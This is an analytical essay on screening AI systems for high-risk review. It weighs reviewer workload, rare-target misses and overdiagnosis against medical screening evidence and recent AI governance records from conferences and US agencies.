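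If reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.95 however many cases they get, Screen B leads to 93 confirmed high-risk systems and Screen A to 76. If B's workload reduced its reviewers' sensitivity to 0.75, they would confirm 73.5 of the 98 high-risk systems it referred, slightly fewer than A's 76, despite doing 378 more reviews.

The break-even sensitivity is 76 divided by 98, or about 0.78, so B is better only if its reviewers have at least 82% of the sensitivity of A's reviewers.

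An organisation could easily fall below the break-even point without noticing. Suppose busy reviewers start to require stronger evidence before confirming a system as high-risk. They will miss more high-risk systems, but they will also wrongly confirm fewer harmless ones. In the standard model from signal detection theory, the evidence for harmless and high-risk systems follows two overlapping bell curves. Under that model, a standard strict enough to lower sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.75 raises specificity from 0.90 to almost 0.99. Wrong confirmations under B drop from 45 to five or six, and the share of confirmed systems that are truly high-risk rises from 67% to 93%. Project teams would complain less and the queue would be shorter, so the review would seem to be improving.

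### Searching for rare targets

Screen B gives reviewers more cases than screen A, and a smaller share of them are high-risk (18%, compared with 47%). Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mostly with images. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target. They missed 7% of targets when the target was present 50% of the time, 16% when it was present 10% of the time, and 30% when it was present 1% of the time.

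If AI reviewers had the same miss rates, they would miss about 7% of the high-risk systems that A refers and 13% of those that B refers, based on logarithmic interpolation. B would still find more high-risk systems, about 85 compared with 74. At a base rate of 1%, where under 2% of B's referrals are high-risk, B would find 7.2 of the ten high-risk systems and A would find 6.6. So rarity alone probably wouldn't make B worse than A, although at low base rates it would remove most of the benefit. B would find fewer than A only if reviewers also became less accurate for another reason, such as haste.

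Professionals also miss rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but one would expect radiologists to try harder in the clinic, where they think the patients are real.

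*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals showed about the same shift as novices. The true shift may be smaller than the average across these comparisons, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

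The effect was stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. This matters for AI review because a reviewer may never find out whether a clearance was correct. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people often began including items in it that they would previously have left out. AI reviewers also sort systems into categories, so a large number of harmless referrals could lead them to call trivial systems high-risk, producing more false positives instead of more misses.

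A particular kind of risk can be rare even when risk in general is common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 types of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who sees privacy problems every week might overlook an agent that can raise its own spending limit.

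I expect the shift towards "absent" to carry over to document review better than the exact miss rates. Someone searching an image decides in seconds or minutes, whereas someone reviewing an AI system has hours and can ask questions. Some laboratory misses may also come from the habit of pressing the "absent" key, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes, and reviewers don't write clearances by reflex. But a reviewer who has cleared 40 systems in a row may well want more evidence before objecting to the next one.

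Long sessions don't necessarily make experts miss more cases. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 360 readers examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they found did not fall over 200 consecutive cases. They recalled 4.7% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.2% by the 200th case, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. These readers set their own pace and chose when to take breaks. A reviewer with 46 systems waiting and a manager asking about each launch date has much less control over both, so the study is better evidence about long sessions than about overload.

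### Overridden alerts and recall limits

Hospital software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions works like a very sensitive intake screen, with the doctor as the second stage. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. A high override rate may be correct, since even a perfect reviewer would clear 82% of Screen B's referrals. Expert judges considered 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. But all five studies that looked at harm found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

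*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied why clinicians ignore alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients or visits made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

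A clinician can dismiss a reminder in seconds while doing something else, whereas examining referrals is an AI reviewer's main job, so the 30% figure does not show how many high-risk systems a reviewer would miss. The pattern still suggests that trivial and repeated warnings do more damage than a large caseload. If an intake form attaches seven warnings to every referral and five are usually irrelevant, the reviewer may stop reading any of them carefully.

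Breast screening programmes protect their second stage by limiting how many women the first stage sends on. The Dutch programme aims to recall fewer than 2.5%, while UK guidelines set limits of 7% for a woman's first screen and 3% for later ones. Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues tested whether the Dutch target made sense in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (2026). During their normal work, 21 radiologists used a sliding scale to rate how suspicious each mammogram looked, producing 40,829 usable ratings. The researchers later checked which women had developed cancer and calculated what other cut-offs would have found.

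The radiologists had marked 2.26% of the mammograms as abnormal. If they had marked one percentage point more, they would have found 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 readings, or one for every 34 extra women marked for recall. If they had marked one point fewer, they would have missed 0.65 more cancers per 1,000, or one for every 15 fewer women marked.

A limit can also be too strict. The Dutch programme recalled only about 1% of women until an earlier simulation showed that recalling more would find many more cancers. In England, Blanks, Wallis and colleagues (*British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*) used data from 11.3 million screening tests to estimate that detection drops off increasingly at recall rates below 4.6% for first screens and 2.6% for later ones. Van der Waal and colleagues cite US studies that put the best rate at 12% to 14% or at 7% to 9%. Because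 these estimates differ so widely, an AI team has no reason to copy any of them. It could still copy the Dutch method by having someone rate how worrying each intake looks and comparing the ratings with what careful reviewers later conclude.

### Workloads at AI review bodies

Machine-learning conferences have a two-stage ethics review in which ordinary reviewers flag papers that raise ethical concerns and ethics reviewers then examine them. At the NeurIPS conference, ordinary reviewers flagged 474 of 10,858 papers in 2022 and 502 of 13,321 in 2023, according to NeurIPS (2023). The conference recruited 396 volunteers as ethics reviewers in 2023, which few companies could do, so even if every flagged paper had three reviews, each volunteer would have averaged fewer than four.

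Most papers flagged at NeurIPS in 2021 seem to have had fixable problems. NeurIPS reported that most of the issues were not serious enough to prevent publication and that it rejected one paper on ethical grounds. An ethics review can also lead authors to change a paper, so the other flags were not necessarily false alarms.

The Association for Computational Linguistics' *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) counts 391 flagged papers, of which the ethics chairs identified 75 as needing a full review. About 20 of these dropped out because the conference rejected them for other reasons or their authors withdrew them. Of the 56 papers with reported decisions, one had no issues, 24 had minor issues, 27 had major issues and four were recommended for rejection. If major issues and recommended rejections count as true positives, 31 of the 391 flagged papers (8%) had serious problems, compared with 31 of the 56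 (55%) that got a full review.

ACL and NeurIPS publish deadlines for ethics review, but these don't show how long the reviews actually took. ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* set a 48-hour target for sorting flagged papers in 2025. NeurIPS gave ethics reviewers 12 days for main-track papers in 2024.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. It received about 450 in the year to June 2026, roughly twice the average for earlier years. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or other autonomous features, which may take longer to review because they can do more things. At 20 hours each, 450 cases would need 9,000 hours, not far below Screen B's total. But we can't tell from the number of cases alone how many the team cleared or whether it had enough time for each.

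### Shorter reviews and fewer repeats

The ACL chairs' quick look at flagged papers is a short middle review, and Screen B could add one too. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour on each of Screen B's 548 referrals, sends 97% of the high-risk systems to full review and clears 80% of the harmless ones. About 185 systems would then get a full review, and the total work would fall from 10,960 hours to about 4,250. The organisation would confirm 90 high-risk systems, 14 more than with Screen A, for about 850 extra hours, or 59 hours per additional system. Without the middle review, each additional system would take more than 400 hours.

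The middle review has to be very sensitive for this to work. If it passed on only 82% of the high-risk systems, the organisation would find no more of them than it does with Screen A. ACL's chairs removed false alarms well, since only one of the 56 reviewed papers had no issue, but the figures don't show how many serious problems were among the roughly 300 papers the chairs did not send on. An hour is long enough to call the project team and look at the system's permissions.

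Some referrals should never reach a reviewer. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* says that a substantial number of papers are flagged because a section is missing or a checklist is incomplete, neither of which justifies a full ethics review. At NeurIPS, 80 of the 362 main-track papers flagged in 2022 had no stated area of concern, and the next year the conference required reviewers to name at least one. An intake system can return incomplete forms to the project team and show the reviewer which answer triggered each referral.

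Batching also saves time. Suppose 200 of B's false alarms are variations on ten common tools, such as meeting transcribers. Spending 40 hours reviewing each kind of tool, then one hour checking that each system fits the approved description, would take 600 hours instead of 4,000. It would also spare reviewers the repetition that Ancker and colleagues linked to ignored reminders. But one mistaken approval could clear a whole group, so the description should specify the data, permissions and use it covers.

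### Limiting caseloads

In 2024, NeurIPS asked its ethics reviewers to take up to five papers each. A limit like this protects the quality of each review, but an organisation that sets one still has to decide what happens to the cases left over. If those systems launch without review, the order in which reviewers take cases determines which systems are reviewed at all.

Suppose the team has time for 400 careful reviews and Screen B refers 548 systems. If the team picks 400 at random, it will confirm about 68 high-risk systems, fewer than the 76 it would confirm by using Screen A and reviewing all 170 of its referrals. If A and B are two cut-offs on the same questionnaire, the team can instead review the 170 systems that A would have flagged first, then spend the other 230 reviews on weaker referrals, and it will confirm about 86.

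Only 18 of the 378 weaker referrals, or about 5%, are high-risk. People tend to miss rare targets, so the organisation should give every reviewer a mix of strong and weak referrals rather than giving anyone only weak ones. It should also hold back the launch of the remaining 148 systems or record who accepted the risk of letting them through.

### Planted test cases

Airport security systems project fake weapons into images of real bags to train and monitor screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting targets this way also helps people find real ones. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the real trials. Students found more of the real targets when the session included extra trials with planted targets, followed by feedback. When there were two possible targets,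 however, the benefit depended on how often the planted ones matched the real one. Planting dangerous hiring tools in the queue might therefore do little to help reviewers notice a dangerous purchasing agent.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only adding bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

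Planted cases are a more promising way to measure whether reviewers have become less accurate. They are hard to disguise in a full review, because a reviewer will want to speak to the team and try the system, but a convincing file may be enough for a one-hour middle review. A small number of planted cases gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted high-risk systems, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity runs from about 0.51 to 0.91. The organisation would have good reason to think sensitivity had fallen below 0.95 but couldn't tell whether it was below the break-even of 0.78.

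### AI assistance for reviewers

An AI system could do the middle review in minutes. If it matched the 88% sensitivity and estimated 6% false positive rate of the language model system in the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, it would send human reviewers 86 of Screen B's high-risk systems and 27 harmless ones. The reviewers would then confirm 82 high-risk systems in about 2,260 hours, more than with Screen A and with less work.

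The 18 high-risk systems that only Screen B flags are probably harder to classify than the benchmark's scenarios. If the AI caught 90% of the 80 stronger cases but only 40% of those 18, the organisation would confirm 75 systems, one fewer than with Screen A.

Having the AI check human clearances may be safer. Overloaded reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.75 would wrongly clear 24 or 25 of the high-risk systems that B refers. If the AI flagged 60% of those and the reviewers corrected each mistake, the number of high-risk systems caught would rise from 73.5 to about 88. At a false positive rate of 6%, reviewers would also reopen about 25 harmless cases that the AI flagged by mistake. The gain would be smaller if the AI and the reviewers tended to miss the same systems, but the AI could not cause a miss by clearing a system on its own.

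The way an AI presents its opinion can affect the reviewer's decision. *The message matters* found that changes to a computer's yes-or-no recommendations affected how well people detected rare cancers. Reviewers should therefore write down their own decision before they see the AI's. When NeurIPS tested a language model that checked authors' answers to its paper checklist, the organisers let only authors use it, to avoid biasing reviewers (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant*, 2024). An organisation could offer project teams similar help with the intake form, which might reduce referrals caused by incomplete or misunderstood answers.

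## Overdiagnosis and the cascade after a positive result

A high-risk label can be unnecessary even when reviewers have plenty of time and make no mistakes. In *Overdiagnosis in Cancer*, Welch and Black (2010) define *overdiagnosis* as the diagnosis of a condition that would never have caused symptoms or death. They distinguish it from a false positive, in which someone tests positive but does not have cancer. An overdiagnosed patient has a tumour that meets the pathologist's criteria for cancer, but it never progresses or grows so slowly that the patient dies of something else first.

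When a form flags a meeting-notes tool for handling employee information, the flag is a false positive that a reviewer can clear. But a program that ranks candidates for promotion meets the usual criteria for a high-risk employment system, so a careful reviewer will confirm the label even if the program would have treated every candidate fairly throughout its use.

Confirmatory review cannot remove overdiagnosis, because reviewers apply the same criteria as the screen, only more carefully. A pathologist can see what a tumour's cells look like now, but not what they will do over the next twenty years. According to Welch and Black, doctors can identify an individual case of overdiagnosis only if the patient goes untreated and later dies of another cause. Doctors treat nearly everyone they diagnose, so they seldom find out. An organisation that puts safeguards on every confirmed system has the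 same difficulty finding out which systems would have been harmless without them.

More sensitive screens tend to make overdiagnosis worse. Suppose Screens A and B both flag the same 80 high-risk systems, 35% of which would cause serious harm without safeguards. Only B flags another 18 high-risk systems, whose answers were less worrying and 10% of which would cause such harm. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.95 confirm 76 of the 80, about 27 of which would have caused harm, and 17 of the 18, fewer than two of which would have. All 17 extra labels are correct, but B requires about 220 extra reviews for each additional harmful deployment it prevents, even if the safeguards always work.

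The medical definition of overdiagnosis must be applied carefully to AI systems, because a risk can justify precautions even if no harm occurs. If 100 systems each have a 10% chance of causing a death, about 90 of them never will, but it still makes sense to require safeguards for all 100. The labels are excessive only if the systems as a group cause so little harm, or the safeguards reduce that harm so little, that the burden of the safeguards outweighs their benefit.

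### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea started a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover the thyroid, but many clinics offered a neck ultrasound for an extra $30 to $50. The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* describes the result, based on a 2014 paper by Welch and two colleagues. Diagnoses of thyroid cancer had risen 15-fold since 1993, while the death rate had not changed.

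The scans could find so many cancers because many people have thyroid cancer without knowing it. Welch and Black describe a study of 101 autopsies in Finland, in which pathologists found small thyroid cancers in 36% of adults. The pathologists cut slices 2.5 millimetres apart and thought thinner slices would reveal cancer in nearly everyone.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020) reported in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* that new diagnoses rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then dropped to 63.5 in 2015 amid growing concern about overdiagnosis. Between 300 and 400 people died of the disease in each of those years. About 93% of patients had surgery. In the 2014 paper's analysis of more than 15,000 operations, 11% of patients were left with underactive parathyroid glands, which control calcium levels,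 and 2% with paralysed vocal cords.

Richer people had more scans and more diagnoses. In 2012 the rate of diagnosis was 148.3 per 100,000 in the richest fifth and 84.8 in the poorest, but the poorest fifth had the highest death rate. Early treatment may not explain the difference, because Kang and colleagues found that the rich also had lower death rates from lung cancer and stroke, for which they had fewer diagnoses. A similar pattern could appear in AI governance, where a department with many high-risk labels may simply have more staff looking for them.

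Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, worry that doctors may since have started to overlook dangerous cancers. Among patients diagnosed in 2013, 0.76 per 1,000 died of thyroid cancer per year of follow-up, compared with 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. Some of that increase is expected, because when doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumours, the remaining patients are sicker on average. If the number of deaths had stayed the same while diagnoses fell from their peak of 91.9 per 100,000 to 50.6, the death rate among patients would have risen about 1.8-fold, but it rose about 3.6-fold.

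The 2018 patients also had less than two years of follow-up, so deaths soon after diagnosis count for more, which may explain much of the remaining increase. According to *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*, the incidence of anaplastic thyroid cancer, a rare and very aggressive type, showed no particular change as total diagnoses rose and fell. But the database that Kim and colleagues used did not record each tumour's type or stage, so they could not rule out missed cases. An organisation that narrows its definition of high-risk AI should also watch for missed cases.

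### Screening infants for neuroblastoma

Neuroblastoma is a childhood cancer that usually releases chemicals into the urine, so a simple test can find it before symptoms appear. Japan began testing infants in Kyoto in 1973 and extended the programme nationwide in the mid-1980s. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) reports that survival in Kyoto rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after screening began.

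The improvement in survival was misleading because many of the additional tumours would have disappeared without treatment. Screening AI systems could mislead in the same way. If an organisation labels 20 systems high-risk and ten of them cause harm, half of the labelled systems have no incidents. If it then labels another 80 that would never have caused harm, 90% have no incidents, although the same ten still cause harm.

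*Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) summarises two studies, one in Canada and one in Germany, that compared screened children with unscreened ones. In Quebec, doctors diagnosed 118 cases, compared with an expected 54.5 without screening, but neither total nor advanced cases fell among children over one. In Germany, 3.5 children per 100,000 births died of neuroblastoma in the states that offered screening and 3.8 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

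The test mostly found tumours that would regress or that doctors could easily cure. The deadliest ones often grew too fast for screening to catch or released too little of the chemicals to be detected. An intake form could likewise find stable, well-documented hiring tools but often miss an agent whose permissions change every month. The number of high-risk systems found would then look impressive while the most dangerous ones went into use.

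Japan halted its programme in 2003. The evidence was mixed. A Japanese study had found 72% lower mortality among children who took part, but only about 10% of the children in the study had not, and Katanoda notes that they may have had a higher risk of dying for other reasons. Later data from Osaka showed no rise in deaths after screening stopped. Woods cites an estimate that the United States and Canada, by testing screening before adopting it, spared 9,200 children unnecessary treatment and another 5,000 a false alarm between 1989 and 2002.

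### What would count as evidence in AI

Overdiagnosis of AI systems would show up as more high-risk labels with no drop in harm. US agencies applied more of these labels in 2025 than in 2024, but their inventories don't record harms, so the increase isn't evidence for or against overdiagnosis. Carter (2017) argues in *Overdiagnosis* that in medicine, too, researchers can't detect overdiagnosis from the number of diagnoses alone and also need data on the benefits and harms of diagnosing people.

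A defender of broad labels can reply that a lack of incidents doesn't show the safeguards were unnecessary. If 100 labelled hiring tools run for three years without an incident, the safeguards may have prevented harm, or there may have been no harm to prevent. Welch and Black consider a similar objection, that deaths stayed level because better treatment offset a real increase in cancer. They think this is unlikely because treatment would have had to improve at exactly the rate needed to offset the increase.

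Their answer is less convincing for AI. Cancer registries have decades of death rates to compare, whereas the number of AI systems, their abilities and people's willingness to report failures can all change within a year. A flat number of incidents could therefore hide a large preventive effect. But someone could make the defender's argument for a useless safeguard too, so an organisation still needs a way to find out which safeguards prevent harm.

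A study of overdiagnosis could start with systems that lose their label, but the 32 federal uses that agencies downgraded between 2024 and 2025 are too few for a good test. If each had a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, there would be a 52% chance that none of them did. A year with no incidents would therefore still be compatible with an annual risk of up to about 9% per use.

A randomised trial would be more convincing. Several organisations could pool their borderline systems and randomly assign them to full or lighter duties. They would need about 280 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between serious incident rates of 1% and 5%. They could use fewer if they measured a more common outcome, such as decisions that staff had to correct. They should not randomise systems that could cause severe or irreversible harm.

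An organisation may get an answer sooner from the records of its safeguards. Suppose it tests 100 labelled systems before launch, and the tests lead to changes in 30. Independent reviewers can judge how many of the original faults would probably have hurt someone. If tests on a category of systems never lead to a change, the category may not need them. To check that the tests aren't just too weak, the organisation can plant a few faults and see whether the testers find them.

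### Narrowing the definition

Reviewers cannot clear systems that meet the criteria, so the only ways to reduce overdiagnosis are to change the criteria or to require less of the systems that meet them. Welch and Black suggest testing higher thresholds for calling a result abnormal, so that doctors can ignore very small tumours. They emphasise growth even more. In lung cancer screening, doctors had already accepted that a small lesion should be growing before they biopsy it.

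In July 2026, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI narrowed the definition of a "safety component" of a regulated product, one of the EU's criteria for high-risk AI. Cooley, which describes the change as a guard against overclassification, explains that AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance will no longer automatically bring high-risk duties if their failure poses no risk to health or safety.

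For example, a toy might contain software that makes its battery last longer. If the worst result of a failure is a flat battery, the manufacturer has a good case that the software is not a safety component. If a failure could make the battery overheat, the manufacturer does not have a good case. The effect of a failure is a better criterion than whether the software has something to do with a safety-related product.

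But legislators had no record of harm under the high-risk rules, because those rules had not yet begun to apply. For AI in products such as toys and medical devices, the deadline is now August 2028. The change therefore depends on a judgement about which failures are harmless, and manufacturers may sometimes get it wrong. Authorities could check that judgement by looking at accidents involving functions that manufacturers had treated as only assistance or optimisation.

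### Care cascades in medicine

A positive result also has consequences beyond the label. Mold and Stein (1986), in *The Cascade Effect in the Clinical Care of Patients*, described how one event in a patient's care can set off a chain of others that becomes increasingly hard to stop. For example, an unclear scan leads to a biopsy, the biopsy causes bleeding, and the bleeding puts the patient in hospital. This can happen even when each doctor responds sensibly to the latest result.

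*Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) measured cascades among 110,183 older Americans who had cataract surgery. Before surgery, some had an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. Guidelines don't recommend the test because the surgery is low-risk and no evidence shows that routine heart tests improve the outcome. Within 90 days, 16% of patients who had the ECG had further tests, treatment or other care that might have resulted from it.

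Some of those patients would have needed that care anyway, so the researchers compared them with patients who had no ECG. Ganguli put the effect at 5 to 11 events per 100 patients, according to a summary reproduced in Links Medicus' *Study*. The ECGs cost Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, about $3.3 million a year, according to the Lown Institute's *When one unnecessary procedure leads to many…*. The follow-up cost more than $35 million, according to the institute's *The frequency and harms of care cascades*.

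Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing*, found that 19% of 75,275 Medicare patients had at least one routine heart, urine or thyroid test at their annual wellness visit. A hospital that counted only the price of the first test would greatly underestimate its spending.

### The cascade after a high-risk label

Suppose a US agency wants software that sorts benefit applications so that caseworkers see the most urgent ones first. The intake form flags the software, and a reviewer confirms that it is high-impact. The team must now write an impact assessment that covers whether the software could push some groups to the back of the queue.

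To answer, the team has to test the software on past applications from different groups. That may require sensitive data the software doesn't use, which brings in the privacy office. If the team also wants to survey applicants, federal law may require it to get approval first, which Brookings says can take six to nine months.

The tests show that the software underrates applications written in poor English. The agency's lawyers want the supplier to fix this and to allow regular checks, but the contract doesn't cover either, so procurement staff have to negotiate a new one. This obstacle would be common, because outside contractors are involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal uses for which Brookings had information. The supplier's fix may also count as a major change, which typically triggers a new security assessment.

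By then the supplier may have replaced the underlying model, in which case the team has to repeat its tests. Brookings warns that a pilot started today may be obsolete before it is widely used. The sponsor moves to another job, the budget runs out and the agency abandons the project. Caseworkers keep reading applications in the order they arrive, and some urgent cases wait for weeks.

Each step in this invented example is reasonable, and the tests found a real fault. Federal procurement and security rules also apply to systems without a high-impact label, but the label adds to the burden because it requires evidence and changes that trigger procurement and security processes. If projects have an 85% chance of getting through each of five steps, only 44% will get through all five.

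The cascade can take more time than the reviews themselves. Screen A leads to 85 high-risk labels and Screen B to 138, including wrong confirmations. If each label leads to 200 hours of further work, B's 53 extra labels add 10,600 hours, while its 378 extra reviews add 7,560. An organisation choosing between A and B should therefore estimate the work that follows confirmation as well as the reviewers' workload.

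Abandoning a project can be a good result if the system was dangerous and nobody could make it safe. It is a bad result if the safeguards were affordable but the project was abandoned while waiting for them, or if employees respond by pasting the same applications into a chatbot that nobody has reviewed. An organisation should record why each labelled project stopped, because a count of cancelled projects could reflect either safety or waste.

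### How labelled teams respond

Teams can also respond to a label by trying to remove it. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the Department of Homeland Security's July 2026 inventory with the January version, and the July version shows several changes to labels and duties. The update came more than three months after 3 April, the deadline for agencies to bring high-impact uses into compliance or safely discontinue them.

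Customs and Border Protection changed a traveller identity tool from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and deleted the risk management information it had previously published. The department also downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition to help detect fraud, saying that the database works as an advanced search function and that its output is not a principal basis for any decision.

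Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status, again without explanation, although the department had said the tool became operational in September 2025. The agency also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all marked "in-progress". As a pilot, the tool could be exempt from OMB's minimum safeguards.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that "the file gets thinner" as soon as the department decides that a system is less risky. His criticism is fair whatever the reason for the changes, because the department removed the evidence about a system's safeguards when it was most useful to outsiders, who needed it to judge whether the downgrade was right.

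The changes do not show that anyone was trying to avoid OMB's rules. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions before publication, and there are possible innocent explanations. Brookings found that in the original 2025 inventory, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) labelled a presumed high-impact use as not high-impact if its output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled similar uses high-impact, while noting that the output was not the sole basis. Customs and Border Protection may later have adopted ICE's reading or learned something new about the tool.

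Two Justice Department offices gave different labels to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. If officials disagree that much about the rules, some labels will depend on who fills in the form.

Homeland Security also retired two Immigration and Customs Enforcement tools labeled high-impact. One scored how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending, and the other screened résumés. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the first had not helped as the agency intended. FedScoop reports no official reason for either decision, so the retirements are not evidence that the label led the agency to drop either a harmful tool or a useful one.

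Even so, teams benefit from avoiding the label, and an organisation should expect some to do so. A team can describe its software as advisory, call a full launch a pilot or leave out a feature until after the review. Screen B may encourage this more than Screen A, because it delays many more projects. If 19% of high-risk teams gave misleading answers under B and none did under A, B would flag about 79 high-risk systems, one fewer than A.

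An organisation can look for signs of avoidance without accusing anyone. It can keep each version of a form and see which answers teams change after learning they face a referral. If the form produces a score, it can check whether many more projects fall just below the cut-off than just above it. Either pattern could also come from honest corrections, so the organisation should look at a few of the systems before concluding anything.

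### Labels that lead to no safeguards

Some teams remove a label, and others keep it but don't complete the safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some required information about risk mitigation. That figure includes systems already running whose safeguards the inventory listed as "in process".

The figure measures what agencies published, not what they did. It also counts a use with one missing answer the same as one with no answers. Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had described its protections for veterans in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. She accepted that the department might still be taking the same care, but said the missing detail gave her much less confidence. By July 2026, Homeland Security had filled in most of its missing sections. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology,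 asked what had been happening to those systems between April and July.

If a label leads to no safeguards, the team has filled in forms and waited for a decision without reducing the risk to people affected by the system. The label may even make matters worse if managers take it to mean that someone has dealt with the problem.

Suppose that only 15% of confirmed high-risk systems get all the safeguards they need. Screen A and its reviewers confirm 76 such systems, so about 11 end up fully protected. Switching to Screen B would raise that to about 14. Keeping Screen A and raising the share with full safeguards from 15% to 20% would fully protect about 15, with no extra reviews. An organisation that often fails to follow up on its labels should fix that before it adopts a more sensitive screen.

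### Reversible steps and watchful waiting

Organisations can limit the damage from unnecessary labels by making the consequences easier to undo. They should be able to lift a label, a launch delay or a monitoring duty when the evidence changes, but should have to keep the record of why they imposed it.

| Consequence of the label | How to make it reversible | What to keep on record |
|---|---|---|
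| High-risk label | Remove it when new evidence shows that the system does not meet the criteria | The old label, the safeguard information and the reason for the change |
| Delay before launch | Launch to a small group first, then expand if tests go well | Test results and the name of the person who approved each expansion |
| Pilot status | Set a maximum number of users and an end date, after which full duties apply | The full safeguard plan, including unfinished parts |
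| Frequent monitoring | Reduce it after an agreed period without serious errors | Errors, complaints and corrected decisions |

A team should run the test most likely to change its decision before it negotiates contracts or trains hundreds of employees. In the benefits example, a two-week trial on old applications could have revealed the language problem while the agency was still free to choose another supplier. Steps that are hard to reverse, such as signing a long contract or closing the old paper process, should come last.

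For some systems, the best response to a correct label may be to wait and watch. Welch and Black describe Japanese doctors who offered this option to the parents of 17 infants with small neuroblastomas that were not obviously doing damage. Eleven couples accepted, and all 11 tumours regressed. Those infants avoided treatment they didn't need, but the doctors had selected them carefully, so the result is weak evidence about children with larger tumours.

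Watchful waiting suits AI systems whose failures are small, easy to notice and easy to correct. Software that suggests training courses to employees might qualify, since an employee can see a poor suggestion and ignore it. Software that rejects job applicants would not qualify, because applicants rarely learn why they were rejected and so can seldom report errors. Watchful waiting is also unsuitable for a system that can cause serious harm before anyone can switch it off.

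The organisation must also decide in advance what would end the waiting. Growth is a useful criterion, as it is for lung lesions. A system could move to full duties when it reaches a set number of users, gains access to new personal data or gets permission to act without approval. Someone outside the project should learn of these changes automatically from access logs and user counts, because a team that benefits from lighter duties has little reason to report that its system no longer qualifies for them.

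Lighter duties could include a short assessment, a named owner and a check of errors every three months, with full testing only if the checks reveal a problem. But *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* warns that repeated monitoring causes patients anxiety, exposes them to physical risks and often leads to treatment anyway. An organisation should apply full duties from the start if its quarterly checks take as long as the full safeguards would have, or if nearly every system ends up with full duties within a year.

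## Deciding how many false positives to accept

Whether to accept Screen B's extra false alarms depends on how bad it is to miss a high-risk system compared with doing a needless review. Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, and Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a rule for it in the 1970s.

Let $c$ be the cost of reviewing a system that turns out to be harmless, and $b$ the net benefit of reviewing one that is truly high-risk. If a system has probability $p$ of being high-risk, the expected gain from a review is $pb$ and the expected waste is $(1-p)c$. The gain is larger when

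$$p > \frac{c}{c+b}.$$

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same threshold as $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and $H$ is the net harm of treating a healthy one.

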